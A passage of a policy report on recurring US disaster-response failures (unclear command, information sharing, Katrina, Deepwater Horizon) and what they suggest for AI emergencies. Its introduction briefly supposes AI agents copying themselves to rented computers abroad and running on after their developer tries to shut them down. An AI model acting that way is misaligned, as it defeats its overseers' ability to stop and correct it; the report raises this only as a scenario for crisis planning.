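# Recurring coordination failures in US disaster response and what they predict for AI crises

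## How is a US disaster response supposed to work?

In the United States, local, state, tribal and federal governments work with charities and private companies to protect people and property after a storm, fire, flood, epidemic or industrial accident. Local officials lead the response. The federal government adds money, supplies and specialists, usually at a governor's request and mostly under the Stafford Act, the 1988 law that lets the President declare an emergency or a major disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which began work in 1979, coordinates the federal response.

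Official reviews of large disasters repeatedly report that nobody was clearly in charge, information stalled, help passed slowly between levels of government, and warnings went unheeded. The same breakdowns could occur in an AI crisis, an emergency in which an AI system's actions, failure or misuse cause the harm and responders must act within minutes to weeks. In a case of misuse, a criminal gang might use an AI model to break into hospital networks in dozens of cities at once. In an accident, an AI system that balances a regional power grid might misread an unusual pattern of demand and black out several states. In a loss of control, people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system, for instance because AI agents have copied themselves to rented computers abroad and keep running after their developer tries to shut them down.

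### The local-first rule

The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) quotes the field's usual summary of how disaster response is designed: "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported." A mayor or county executive leads the response in the community, the governor leads the state's response, and the President leads only the federal part. A FEMA official at a flood cannot order the sheriff to evacuate a town. Under the Stafford Act, the federal government supplements state and local efforts, and a governor who wants federal aid must show that the state cannot cope without it.

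Federal agencies take the lead, however, when the Constitution or a statute gives them the main responsibility, as with damage to federal property. The FBI also leads law enforcement after a terrorist attack.

### One request, from county to federal agency

Suppose a flood cuts the power at a county's water treatment plant, and the county has no generator large enough to restart the pumps. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) sets out the order in which officials ask for help. The county turns first to local charities and to neighbouring counties, many of which have signed mutual aid agreements to lend equipment and crews. If they cannot help, it asks the state. The governor can declare a state emergency, send in state agencies and the National Guard, and borrow from other states through the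 Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all fifty states have joined.

A governor requests federal help only after judging that the state's own capacity has run out. The governor then usually asks FEMA for a joint damage assessment, in which federal, state and local officials survey the damage. Next, the governor sends a formal request to the head of FEMA's regional office, with an estimate of the damage, an account of what the state has already committed and a list of the kinds of aid it wants. The regional office analyses the request and sends a recommendation to FEMA headquarters. Headquarters advises the President, who alone decides. If the President refuses, the governor may appeal once, within 30 days.

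The President's decision is the least predictable step. The Associated Press, in *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid* (2026), reported in July that Americans were routinely waiting weeks or even months for approval after major disasters. FEMA uses damage thresholds to guide its advice, but the President does not have to follow them. States Newsroom, in *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026), cited a Politico count from March in which President Trump had approved 89 per cent of requests from Republican-led states and 23 per cent from Democratic-led ones. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told the same outlet that politics did not fully explain the gap, because many of the refusals were for snowstorms, for which the administration wants to end federal aid, and many snowy states have Democratic leaders.

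After a declaration makes the aid lawful, the governor names a state coordinating officer, and the President or FEMA's leadership names a federal coordinating officer to work alongside them. To get the county a generator, the state fills in a resource request form. In FEMA's flowchart, staff then check whether FEMA can meet the need from its own stocks or by buying the item. If it cannot, FEMA issues a mission assignment, a work order that directs another federal agency to carry out a specific task. For emergency power, that agency would probably be the Army Corps of Engineers.

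FEMA's *Mission Assignments* (2020) sets the terms on which FEMA assigns work to other federal agencies. The state's authorised representative must sign for the help, the state must have exhausted its own means of providing it, and the state normally pays up to a quarter of the cost. The work should end within 60 days of the declaration unless FEMA extends the deadline. If the Army Corps of Engineers installs a generator, for example, it bills FEMA, which pays from the Disaster Relief Fund. An agency that sends teams without FEMA's approval is not reimbursed, and FEMA may not assign an agency work that is already among its own legal duties. These two rules protect the fund, but they also mean that officials may have to settle who pays before anyone starts work. Once an agency has an assignment, though, it need not wait for FEMA's accounting system to record it.

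The path therefore contains several federal-state handoffs, which are transfers of requests, resources or command between local, state and federal government. Several shortcuts exist for urgent cases:

- The President can declare an emergency before a storm arrives. Puerto Rico had such a declaration on 18 September 2017, two days before Hurricane Maria made landfall.
- FEMA can task other agencies to prepare, entirely at federal expense, when a declaration is "likely and imminent", but it cannot yet give the state direct help.
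- FEMA and its partner agencies draft the wording and costs of common tasks in advance. These pre-scripted assignments save drafting time, but each one still needs the full approval process when the disaster comes.
- Certain senior FEMA officials can give an assignment by word of mouth and confirm it in writing afterwards.
- For the most severe events FEMA can waive the joint damage assessment. The first round of aid is then usually limited, and assessors must still do the survey later.

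The President can also declare an emergency without a governor's request when the emergency is mainly a federal responsibility. President Clinton did so after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and President Trump did so for the whole country on 13 March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Who gives orders at the scene

The aid path determines who sends and pays for the generator. A separate system, the Incident Command System, determines who directs the people using it. It is a standard structure of roles and reporting lines for running an emergency. An incident commander sets the objectives and oversees four chiefs, who run operations, gather information and write the next plan, find supplies, and track costs. Each responder reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor handles only a few people, so the structure adds layers as the emergency grows. The commander may fill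 every role alone at a house fire, while a large wildfire needs hundreds of people in the same structure.

California's fire services developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, through a programme called FIRESCOPE, to manage wildfires that drew crews from many agencies. FEMA's training course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* traces today's national doctrine to that programme. The federal government published the doctrine in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017.

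FEMA teaches the Incident Command System as one of four structures that have to fit together. Under that system, a command post directs work at the scene. Emergency operations centres, usually in government buildings some distance away, collect information and find resources. In the textbook design, their main job is to support the response, not command it. A group of senior officials sets priorities when several incidents compete for the same crews, and a joint information system keeps public statements consistent.

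Many disasters fall under several authorities at once. In these cases, the agencies, and sometimes a company, form a unified command. They set shared objectives and work from one plan, but each agency keeps its legal authority. After a chemical fire beside a river, for example, the unified command might include a fire chief, a state environmental official and a Coast Guard officer. None of them is in charge of the others, so they have to agree. Unified command depends on each agency sending someone who can make commitments on its behalf.

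### Three legal tracks

The powers of the people in that command post depend on the kind of emergency. The Stafford Act governs most disaster responses. Oil spills fall under the National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations, and serious cyber incidents under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016.

| Track | What starts it | Who directs | Who does the work | Who pays |
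|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | A presidential declaration, usually at a governor's request | Local and state officials; FEMA coordinates federal aid | Local and state responders, then the federal agencies that FEMA tasks | Federal government, normally at least 75% of eligible costs; the state covers the rest |
| National Contingency Plan | A spill of oil or release of a hazardous substance | A federal on-scene coordinator, from the Coast Guard on the coast and usually the Environmental Protection Agency inland | The responsible party, under federal direction | The responsible party, within legal limits |
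| Presidential Policy Directive 41 | A significant cyber incident | No single commander: the FBI leads the investigation, CISA the technical help to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the intelligence support | The victim restores its own systems, with federal help if it accepts | Mostly the victim |

CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the civilian federal agency for cyber defence. In an oil spill, the responsible party is the company that caused the spill and must contain it and pay for it. Oil spill law gives the company a large role because it usually owns the equipment and knows the well or ship. The cyber directive leaves repairs to the victim for a similar reason, but it gives no federal official the power to direct the work.

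The Stafford Act allows the President to declare a major disaster or an emergency. Since 1988, a "major disaster" has had to be a natural catastrophe or, whatever its cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An "emergency" is any occasion on which the President finds that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe, and it brings a narrower range of aid. The federal government has refused declarations for events outside the major-disaster definition. President George H. W. Bush refused Alaska a declaration after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, and in 2016 the federal government refused Michigan a major disaster declaration for the contaminated water in Flint. FEMA may still provide coordinators for such events. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so eleven times in 2022 and 2023. By comparison, in 2023 alone it was assisting with 84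 declared emergencies and major disasters.

Two tracks can also conflict in a single event. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, federal officials directed the response, as the National Contingency Plan requires, while the national framework for other disasters builds up from local government. Admiral Thad Allen, the Coast Guard officer who led the national response, said afterwards that trying to reconcile the two systems in the middle of a disaster "is not a good business practice", and called for changes in law and doctrine.

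### The disasters and their reviewers

The evidence on how this design performs comes mainly from after-action reports, which are written after an emergency or exercise and describe what happened, what failed and what should change. Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, found that responders often borrow their review method from the US Army, which developed it in the 1970s. In a full review, people evaluate the incident, identify lessons and then change their behaviour. Often a single agency writes the report, so one disaster can produce several accounts, each from an organisation that saw only part of it and has a reputation to protect.

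Commission reports are written by people further removed from the response. A president, governor or legislature appoints a panel, which may hold hearings and may have the power to compel testimony. Congressional committees, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, also publish reviews, and some local governments hire consultants to write them. No permanent federal body investigates disasters in general the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The International Association of Emergency Managers has asked for one, and also wants FEMA to require and fund after-action reports for smaller disasters.

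The table lists the disasters that supply most of the evidence.

| Event | Date | Deaths or scale | Main reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Pennsylvania | 28 March 1979 | Partial reactor meltdown; no immediate deaths | Presidential (Kemeny) commission |
| Hurricane Katrina, Gulf Coast | 29 August 2005 | About 1,400 to 1,800 deaths, depending on the count | White House; House and Senate committees |
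| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico | 20 April 2010 | 11 deaths; more than 200 million gallons of oil | Presidential commission; Coast Guard |
| Hurricane Sandy, north-eastern states | 29 October 2012 | About 160 US deaths | FEMA |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico | 20 September 2017 | An estimated 2,975 deaths | FEMA; Government Accountability Office |
| COVID-19 pandemic | National emergency from March 2020 | More than 1.1 million US deaths | Government Accountability Office; House subcommittee |
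| Lahaina fire, Hawaii | 8 August 2023 | 102 deaths | Fire Safety Research Institute, for the state attorney general |
| Los Angeles fires | From 7 January 2025 | At least 30 deaths; more than 16,000 structures | McChrystal Group, for Los Angeles County |
| Texas Hill Country floods | 4 July 2025 | More than 130 deaths | Committees of the Texas legislature |

Death tolls depend heavily on method. Puerto Rico's government at first attributed 64 deaths to Maria and later adopted 2,975, which researchers at George Washington University had estimated from excess mortality. Death tolls also leave out much of the burden on responders. The Los Angeles fires, for example, displaced about 150,000 people, according to ProPublica.

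### A design under revision

The federal part of this design is now in dispute. In January 2025 President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council, which approved its final report on 7 May 2026. According to the Washington Times (2026), the council complained that FEMA turns local disasters into national events too readily and has become a bottleneck for decisions. The first of its ten recommendations, listed in NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), is to equip state and local governments to lead with federal support, which is already the rule on paper. The larger proposed changes concern money. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes proposals to raise the damage thresholds for declarations and to replace repayment for individual repair projects with a lump sum set by a formula.

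The council wanted two to three years to phase in its plan, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reported that at least half of the recommendations need Congress to act. The administration could change the declaration criteria on its own. Fugate said it had not formally done so by early September, though he thought it was already applying a stricter standard to smaller disasters.

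FEMA's own definition of emergency management changed faster. In late September 2026 its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that describes the field as the "strategic coordination of emergency services" to protect people and property and keep essential operations running. Gardner (2026) reported in *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* that the memorandum took effect immediately. The new definition leaves out recovery and mitigation, the work of rebuilding and of reducing future damage. Both remain FEMA's duties by statute, which a memorandum cannot repeal.

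The council's plan had not reached that stage by late October. *Trump Administration Moves To Shift Disaster Relief Responsibility Away From Federal Government* (Prior, 2026) described the administration as still laying the groundwork. A few days later, Hamilton told state emergency directors in Little Rock to build their own reserves and plan to handle most disasters without federal help. He said the changes could begin within six months. Both remarks come from a recording obtained by Politico and relayed in a newsletter, *They Just Cancelled Your Disaster Insurance. Nobody Sent You the Letter* (Hopkins, 2026).

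## Do official reviews really find the same failures again and again?

Reviewers of US disasters keep reporting two of the failures, confused command and poor information sharing, and the more careful studies of their reports support this. Those studies hardly measured the other two, slow help between levels of government and unheeded warnings, so the evidence for them comes mostly from individual disasters. Every study of this kind also counts what reviewers chose to write down, which doesn't reliably show how often responses fail.

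### The study behind the claim

People who argue that disaster lessons go unlearned often cite an article by Donahue and Tuohy. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Operational Lessons Learned in Disaster Response* (2015) and the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) both rely on that article for this point, so the agreement between the three publications adds little independent evidence.

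Donahue and Tuohy first interviewed experienced responders informally. They next read reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, leaving out exercises and military operations, and noted the lessons each report highlighted. Their appendix lists 21 documents, among them the 9/11 Commission's report, Florida's review of Hurricane Andrew and four accounts of the Oklahoma City bombing. They then spent a day with eleven senior incident managers and asked which problems came up at every incident. Several managers immediately named "unclear, multiple, conflicting, uncooperative, and isolated command structures", and everyone else nodded.

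The managers' answers fell into five areas, which largely matched the reports:

- **Command.** Each agency set up its own command post and assumed that a larger structure would appear. One manager summed it up: "People ask 'who's in charge?' The response is usually, 'Of what?'"
- **Communications.** Disasters destroy equipment, but the managers put more of the blame on agencies that would not agree on a shared system or learn to use it properly.
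- **Planning.** Agencies often kept plans vague to avoid settling who had authority, and front-line staff did not know what the plans required.
- **Resource management.** Normal purchasing was too slow, and several agencies might each count the same borrowed equipment as part of their own reserves.
- **Public relations.** Agencies gave out inconsistent instructions, and some people had no means of following them.

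Donahue and Tuohy called their reading of the reports "systematic, but informal" and said they used no formal coding. In formal coding, researchers sort each statement into defined categories, usually with two people working separately so that they can compare results. Without it, a reader cannot tell how many of the 21 documents described a given problem, or how badly it hurt the response. Their summary table marks the topics that came up in eight incidents, whether responders handled them well or badly. The managers were not a fully independent check either, because several had worked on Katrina, the September 11 attacks or the Oklahoma City bombing, which the documents also covered.

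### Studies that coded the reports

*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) applied a stricter method to reports from a national lessons database run by FEMA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security. Fifty-five reports covered the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–2010, and 36 covered Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Just over half of the 91 reports came from state health departments. Two reviewers independently sorted the statements about three subjects into themes, then settled their differences by discussion.

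| Subject | Reports describing a problem | Statements | Most common themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency operations | 32 | 179 | Confused roles (23%), weak use of the Incident Command System (17%), poor situation reports (14%) |
| Information sharing | 31 | 81 | Sharing with outside partners (31%), lack of training in the technology (27%), keeping track of information (25%) |
| Public information and warning | 41 | 116 | Communication about the vaccine (15%), running helplines (14%), slow release of information (12%) |

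The percentages are shares of the statements on each subject, so they do not mean that roles were confused in 23 per cent of responses. Only about a third of the 91 reports described any problem with emergency operations. The other responses may have gone smoothly, or their reviewers may have left the subject out.

The best evidence that failures recur is that they were similar in two very different kinds of emergency. Confused roles accounted for 26 per cent of the statements on operations in the pandemic and 18 per cent in the hurricanes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study contains almost nothing on storm warnings, since 112 of the 116 statements on public information came from the pandemic. Most of those were about how health agencies released information, and few were about whether anyone acted on it.

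*An Analysis of After Action Reports From Texas Hurricanes* (2021) comes closer to testing whether failures persist, because it compares one state at two dates. It covers 16 reports on Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Two reviewers coded the reports independently, a third settled disagreements, and they identified 500 problems, along with proposed solutions. Five problems from 2005 came up again in 2017: managing volunteers and checking their credentials, handling donations, sharing information, working out which evacuees needed a medical shelter, and finding enough transport for evacuations. Most of these are specific enough for their recurrence to be informative, but the five do not include unclear command.

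*Analyzing After-Action Reports From Hurricanes Andrew And Katrina* (Knox, 2013) compared Florida's review of Andrew in 1992 with three federal reports on Katrina in 2005. Many of the recommendations reappeared, some of them modified, and Knox concluded that officials had not learned the earlier lessons. But Andrew did most of its damage in Florida, and Katrina in Louisiana and Mississippi, so some officials in 2005 may have been making mistakes that Florida had already corrected.

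Reviews of COVID-19 reports are broader but add less to this question. CNA (2023), a research organisation, held a seminar on its meta-analysis of more than 75 after-action reports. The topics included command and control, data systems and logistics, which fits the earlier pattern, but a list of topics does not show how often each one went wrong. *Lessons Learned from the Lessons Learned in Public Health* (2023) gathered 78 lessons from studies around the world, and coordination between health services and other organisations was among the most frequent. The United States had no official commission report to compare with these reviews. NPR (2023) reported that efforts to create a commission had stalled in Congress and that a private group had published its own investigation instead.

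### Why agencies identify lessons and do not learn them

Suppose a fire department cannot talk to crews from the next county because the two use different radio systems. The department can recommend a shared system in its review, but it cannot make the neighbouring county buy one. Donahue and Tuohy concluded that most big lessons cross agency boundaries in this way. When the agencies' separate reports conflict, nobody is responsible for deciding which is right.

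Fear of blame and lawsuits also leads authors to remove the details that would make a lesson useful. Savoia and colleagues found that one agency recommended a "robust crisis emergency response communication plan" without saying what it would contain.

By the time a report appears, the people who could act on it may have left or lost interest. One local manager told Donahue and Tuohy about the politicians: "Five minutes after that incident is over, they're on to something else." According to the National Academies, building changes into plans and procedures often takes four to five years, which is at least a full term for most governors. Money is also short. Fire and police departments cannot easily take crews off duty for training, and a new procedure that nobody has rehearsed tends to fail under stress. An Oklahoma City chief recalled that the department thought it had learned from the 1995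 bombing but had the same problems at its next major incident.

Someone also has to be responsible for seeing that fixes are made. After Katrina, Congress required FEMA to track corrective actions, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *National Preparedness* (2020) that FEMA headquarters still had no formal system for doing so. FEMA had adopted a military lessons database after a GAO recommendation in 2016, but had stopped using it by July 2019. Officials said it was not user-friendly. Staff then kept lists in Excel files, and regional offices that passed a problem up to headquarters generally could not see what became of it. FEMA launched a new tracking system in June 2022, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, but the closure does not show whether FEMA fixes the problems recorded in the system.

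Counts of unfinished recommendations can make the backlog look worse than it is. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that FEMA had not implemented 98 of 115 recommendations, but 74 of those 98 were less than six months old (DHS OIG, 2021).

In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Birkland argues for a less charitable explanation, that officials often produce reports mainly to show they are doing something. He calls these reports "fantasy learning documents". Sometimes officials change policy before anyone has investigated, or the investigation is plainly incomplete and states the obvious. In other cases the changes have little to do with what investigators recommended, because people with a favourite policy use the disaster to promote it.

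Birkland's example of an obviously incomplete report is the White House review of Katrina. That review is also one of Donahue and Tuohy's 21 documents, and one of their opening examples of command failure comes from it. If Birkland is right, some lessons recur partly because they are familiar and safe to write.

Agencies sometimes learn. Birkland credits the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* with real changes at NASA, including closer inspection of heat shields. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study pointed to the 1999 Columbine school shooting. Within eighteen months, police tactical teams across the country had changed how they respond to a gunman. It helped that parents everywhere were afraid, that the local police admitted they had handled the shooting wrongly, and that the new procedure reached every department through an existing police network.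 It probably also helped that police could make the change without waiting for other services.

Governments may also learn a lesson and later abandon it. According to the National Academies, local governments on the Mississippi coast restricted building near the shore after Hurricane Camille in 1969. They later allowed casinos there, and Katrina badly damaged the same shore. A reviewer in 2005 could easily have concluded that nobody had learned the lesson.

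### Reasons to doubt the pattern

The reports that researchers compare over-represent responses to severe disasters. FEMA's policy called for a review after every major disaster, but GAO found that it had completed reviews for only 29 per cent of those between January 2017 and early January 2020. Because they were short of staff, the regional offices gave priority to the most severe disasters, which are the most likely to overwhelm a response.

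The health reports were an even more selective sample. *Public Health Response Systems In-Action* asked local health departments about more than 120 incidents. The departments had written some kind of report on 80 per cent of them, but only 2 per cent of the incidents led to a report in the national database that Savoia and colleagues later searched. A study like theirs would be unlikely to include a response that went well and that nobody outside the county heard about.

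Reviewers also tend to look for faults, and few test their conclusions. *Quality Assessment of After Action Reports* (Patel, 2019) scored 38 public health reports against eleven standards of sound research. They averaged 5.18 points out of 22. No report described looking for evidence against its own findings or checking those findings with the people who had supplied the information. Patel acknowledged that some authors may have done more than they wrote down, but thought it more likely that their methods were weak.

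Categories such as command, communications, planning and supplies are also so broad that almost any mistake will fit under one of them. Every large response needs all four, so the headings will recur even if the mistakes are new each time. In the Texas study, a single category for policies, plans, procedures and partnerships covered 45.2 per cent of the problems from 2005 and 39.9 per cent of those from 2017. Donahue and Tuohy themselves wrote that it was "no surprise" to find problems in the areas where responders spend most of their effort.

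Savoia and colleagues collected details that show one label can cover different problems. In the pandemic, trouble communicating with outside partners mostly meant that health departments had no working links with schools, private companies and clinics. In the hurricanes, agencies misunderstood one another because they used different terms, and storms knocked out radio and wireless systems. A contact list would help with the first problem but not the others. This objection weakens general claims about "communications" and "planning" more than it weakens a finding such as confused roles, which describes a particular fault and turned up in both kinds of emergency.

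Hindsight distorts reviews most when they judge how officials responded to warnings. Suppose a county receives thirty flash-flood warnings in ten years, and only the last is followed by deaths. A reviewer who already knows the death toll reads the messages and finds the danger obvious. To judge the officials fairly, the reviewer would also need to know how the other twenty-nine warnings looked when they arrived and what thirty evacuations would have cost, but a review of the one fatal flood includes neither.

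Other biases lead reviews to underreport failures. An agency that fears blame will leave them out, and the managers told Donahue and Tuohy that officials too often announce successful exercises and keep quiet about the problems. The record may therefore exaggerate how often responses fail while understating how badly the worst ones went.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would follow the same organisations through two similar emergencies, with a reform in between. Researchers would choose their measures before the second emergency, such as the hours between a county's request for generators and their arrival. They would count every response, including the successful ones, and people who had not run the responses would score them.

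Few reviews have a comparable follow-up. *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews* (Brennan and Abimbola, 2024) found three such pairs in the World Health Organization's public collection, all from African countries. The most useful pair concerns Lassa fever, a viral disease, in Nigeria. The 2017 review reported unsafe burials and a lack of isolation centres. By the 2018 review, treatment centres had trained teams and one state had a safe burial team. The death rate among confirmed and probable cases was 25 per cent in the 2018 outbreak, down from 28.7 per cent in the previous one. However, better detection of milder cases could account for some of that fall, and the same national agency produced both reviews.

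The closest American equivalent is Hurricane Gustav, which struck Louisiana in 2008, three years after Katrina. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, called the two storms a rare chance to see whether new plans and procedures had changed the outcome. Before Gustav, the main organisations had met several times and identified the people who would take part. But Gustav was weaker than Katrina when it reached Louisiana, and it came ashore south-west of New Orleans. Both the reforms and the differences between the storms could have contributed to any improvement in 2008, and one pair of hurricanes is not enough to show how much each mattered.

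## Why is it unclear who is in charge?

Confused roles are among the best documented recurring failures, but reviewers use phrases like "unclear command" for three different problems. Suppose a flood reaches a chemical plant and someone has to decide whether to evacuate the town. First, the county and the state may both have the power to order an evacuation and disagree about whether to do it. Second, no official may have a power that is needed, such as the power to make the plant's owner reveal what is in the tanks. Third, the mayor may have the power to order an evacuation but not know it, or know it and hesitate.

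The remedies differ too. When officials' powers overlap, they can agree beforehand whose decision counts. When officials lack a power, they need a new law or a delegation from someone who holds it. When they have a power but don't use it, they mostly need training and practice.

### Two federal leaders in Louisiana

Until 2005 the federal coordinating officer led the federal response on the ground after a Stafford Act declaration. In January 2005 the Department of Homeland Security issued a National Response Plan that added another leader, the principal federal official, chosen by the department's secretary. The Senate committee that investigated Katrina concluded in *Failures in National Response Plan* (2006) that the plan never clearly separated the two jobs. The principal federal official was supposed to be the "lead federal official" but had no power to direct the coordinating officer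 or anyone else.

The department had some warning. In April 2005 it ran a large terrorism exercise, TOPOFF 3, and in May its staff reported confusion "at all levels" about who was responsible for what. Its inspector general did not single out the confusion between these two posts until November, after the hurricane.

When Katrina struck on 29 August, the overlap caused little trouble at first. The next day, the Secretary, Michael Chertoff, made FEMA's director, Michael Brown, the principal federal official. According to the White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), Brown could direct the coordinating officers because they already worked for FEMA. But the plan barred the principal federal official from holding another job, so the two roles worked together only because Chertoff had not followed it.

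The conflict began when Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who later led the Deepwater Horizon response, replaced Brown. Allen set up a separate command in New Orleans and began directing operations, but only William Lokey, the coordinating officer for Louisiana, could commit federal money, and he was working beside state officials in Baton Rouge. A military task force under General Honoré took requests directly from parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties. Jeff Smith, the state's coordinator, told the House committee behind *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that there were "literally three separate Federal commands". Lokey admitted, "I was not in charge of all the federal operations in the field."

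About three weeks after Allen took over, the government also made him the coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. Giving both jobs to one person removed the overlap, although the plan was never meant to work that way. Other federal agencies could still resist. Allen complained that when they disliked an instruction from the field, they asked their headquarters in Washington to reverse it.

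Confusion over who was in charge seems to have delayed the evacuation of the Superdome, where thousands of people had taken shelter. On the night of 30 August, a FEMA official, Phil Parr, and the Louisiana National Guard planned a helicopter evacuation that would take about 30 hours, and they were ready to start in the morning. Meanwhile, the governor had told the head of the state's Guard to ask for active-duty troops, and the Guard's planners were told to stop because Honoré would be taking charge. FEMA did not know about the request. Parr estimated that the change delayed the evacuation by 24 hours, but he had helped make the plan that was dropped, and his estimate can't be verified because the plan was never carried out.

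### Places without a commander, and powers nobody used

Elsewhere in New Orleans, agencies did not try to take control. National Guard officers at the Superdome said the police were in command there, while the senior police officer said the Guard had always been in command. Scott Wells, Lokey's deputy, arrived on 31 August and found "nobody in charge, and no unified command". No one was collecting requests or deciding which were most urgent. At the Convention Center, no agency tried to set up a command until 2 September, four days after landfall.

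Flooding explains much of the confusion over who was in charge after Hurricane Katrina, because it had driven the New Orleans police, the city's emergency managers and the National Guard out of their headquarters. Federal doctrine assumes that a response starts with local government and builds up from there. William Carwile, the coordinating officer for Mississippi, told the Senate committee that it was "difficult to build from the bottom up if there is no bottom".

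Chertoff, by contrast, could have activated the National Response Plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex, under which federal agencies would send help without waiting for a state to ask, but he never did. Officials later argued that the annex was only for disasters that strike without notice, but the Senate committee found no such limit in the text. The department had also not issued the annex's supplement, an hour-by-hour schedule of what each agency would send. The supplement was almost finished by late 2004, but the Defense Department objected to an agreement on who would pay for some medical care. The committee doubted that the schedule would have been enough for a disaster of Katrina's size.

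On 30 August Chertoff declared Katrina an "Incident of National Significance", but under the plan it had automatically become one on 27 August, when President Bush issued an emergency declaration. Chertoff testified that he had been advised the step was unnecessary but took it as a formality before a cabinet meeting. Robert Stephan, who had led the writing of the plan, had the impression that Chertoff's staff did not realise their mistake until Stephan pointed it out.

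Few of the people using the plan had practised with it. It ran to more than 400 pages, and some of the online training lasted only 15 to 20 minutes. Louisiana brought in consultants to teach its emergency staff the Incident Command System on 30 and 31 August, while New Orleans was under water. White House reviewers found that many federal staff needed the same training. Mississippi had trained its county emergency managers beforehand, and Carwile said the system worked well there. That supports the case for training, though Mississippi did not have to evacuate a flooded city the size of New Orleans.

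Investigators could not always establish who was at fault. Brown called Louisiana's state government "dysfunctional" and said it had no clear chain of command. Smith called Brown's account "just plain bull". The House committee listened to recordings of the state's conference calls and found the calls orderly, but the recordings stopped at landfall, when the parishes lost their phone lines. For the most important days, the committee had only the accounts of officials who were defending their own conduct.

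### State officials, the Coast Guard and BP

Five years later, officials in the same Gulf states expected the Stafford Act's local-first rule, which they knew from hurricanes. But after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig sank in April 2010, the National Contingency Plan instead gave the final decision to a federal on-scene coordinator from the Coast Guard. That officer worked in a unified command with state coordinators and BP, the responsible party.

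*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes the conflict. Advisers to Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, reportedly spent days working out which set of rules applied. The state already had a designated spill coordinator, but Jindal took over the role after about eleven days. Every state decision then had to go through his office, which slowed the work. All five Gulf governors made themselves state coordinator at some point, but the disputes were worst in Louisiana.

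State governments had signed the spill plans, but a Coast Guard officer recalled showing one to a state official who replied, "I didn't sign that." The officer took this to mean that nobody had ever explained the contents. Local governments were even less involved, and the regional plan described no role for them. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), Allen, now the national incident commander, described two missed chances to practise. A 2002 exercise in New Orleans simulated a well blowout about 80 miles from the site of the real one, but nobody from the parishes took part. Cabinet-level officials did not take part in another spill exercise the month before the disaster.

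The fiercest arguments were over boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil away from the shore. The Coast Guard wanted to put it where oil was most likely to arrive, while each state and parish wanted its whole coastline protected. Responders were told to "keep the parishes happy" and laid boom even in channels where fast tides made it useless. Some parish presidents later ordered that no one remove response equipment, and Coast Guard crews were threatened with arrest if they moved it. BP made matters worse by giving $25 million each to four states in early May, and smaller sums to parishes, without going through the unified command. Some states and parishes bought their own boom, which left less for the Coast Guard to distribute.

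The public also doubted that the government was in charge of BP. It was legally in charge, and Allen issued 17 directives to the company. But BP controlled the underwater robots at the well, 5,000 feet down, and the ships above it. The Coast Guard's expertise was in cleaning up oil on the surface, and some of its officers told the commission's staff that they had been observers more than participants in BP's first attempts to stop the leak. In an AI accident, the company that built the model might have the same advantage in equipment and expertise over the officials supervising it.

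The government eventually gained more control when Energy Secretary Steven Chu assembled a team of scientists from outside the Coast Guard, which gained a veto over BP's plans for the well. But the team had no formal place in the unified command. The trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal reported in *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* that the scientists worked in BP's Houston headquarters, 15 floors away from the Coast Guard's staff.

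Senior federal officials also took over decisions the plan assigned to others. A regional group of agencies was supposed to decide whether to use dispersants, chemicals that break oil into small droplets, and had approved their use on the surface years earlier. As public concern grew, Lisa Jackson, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, began making these decisions instead. Commission staff thought this might have made officials more accountable, but it left responders unsure who had the authority.

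Even the national incident commander's authority to direct BP depended on a separate post. Allen had that authority as head of the Coast Guard, a job Allen left on 25 May while remaining national incident commander. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had to delegate the authority back so that Allen could still legally give BP orders.

In the *National Incident Commander's Report*, Allen blamed the "political and social nullification" of the oil spill plan, meaning that politicians and the public refused to accept it. Allen, who had run the response system, considered its basic structure sound and mainly wanted officials to learn it and take part in exercises. The commission's staff, who relied heavily on interviews with Coast Guard officers, were more willing to change the structure. Among other changes, they suggested giving local governments their own coordinator in the command,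 as spill plans in Alaska and San Francisco already did. Relations with the Gulf parishes improved after the Coast Guard sent senior officers to work with them in late May, more than a month into the spill.

### A lead agency without the means to lead

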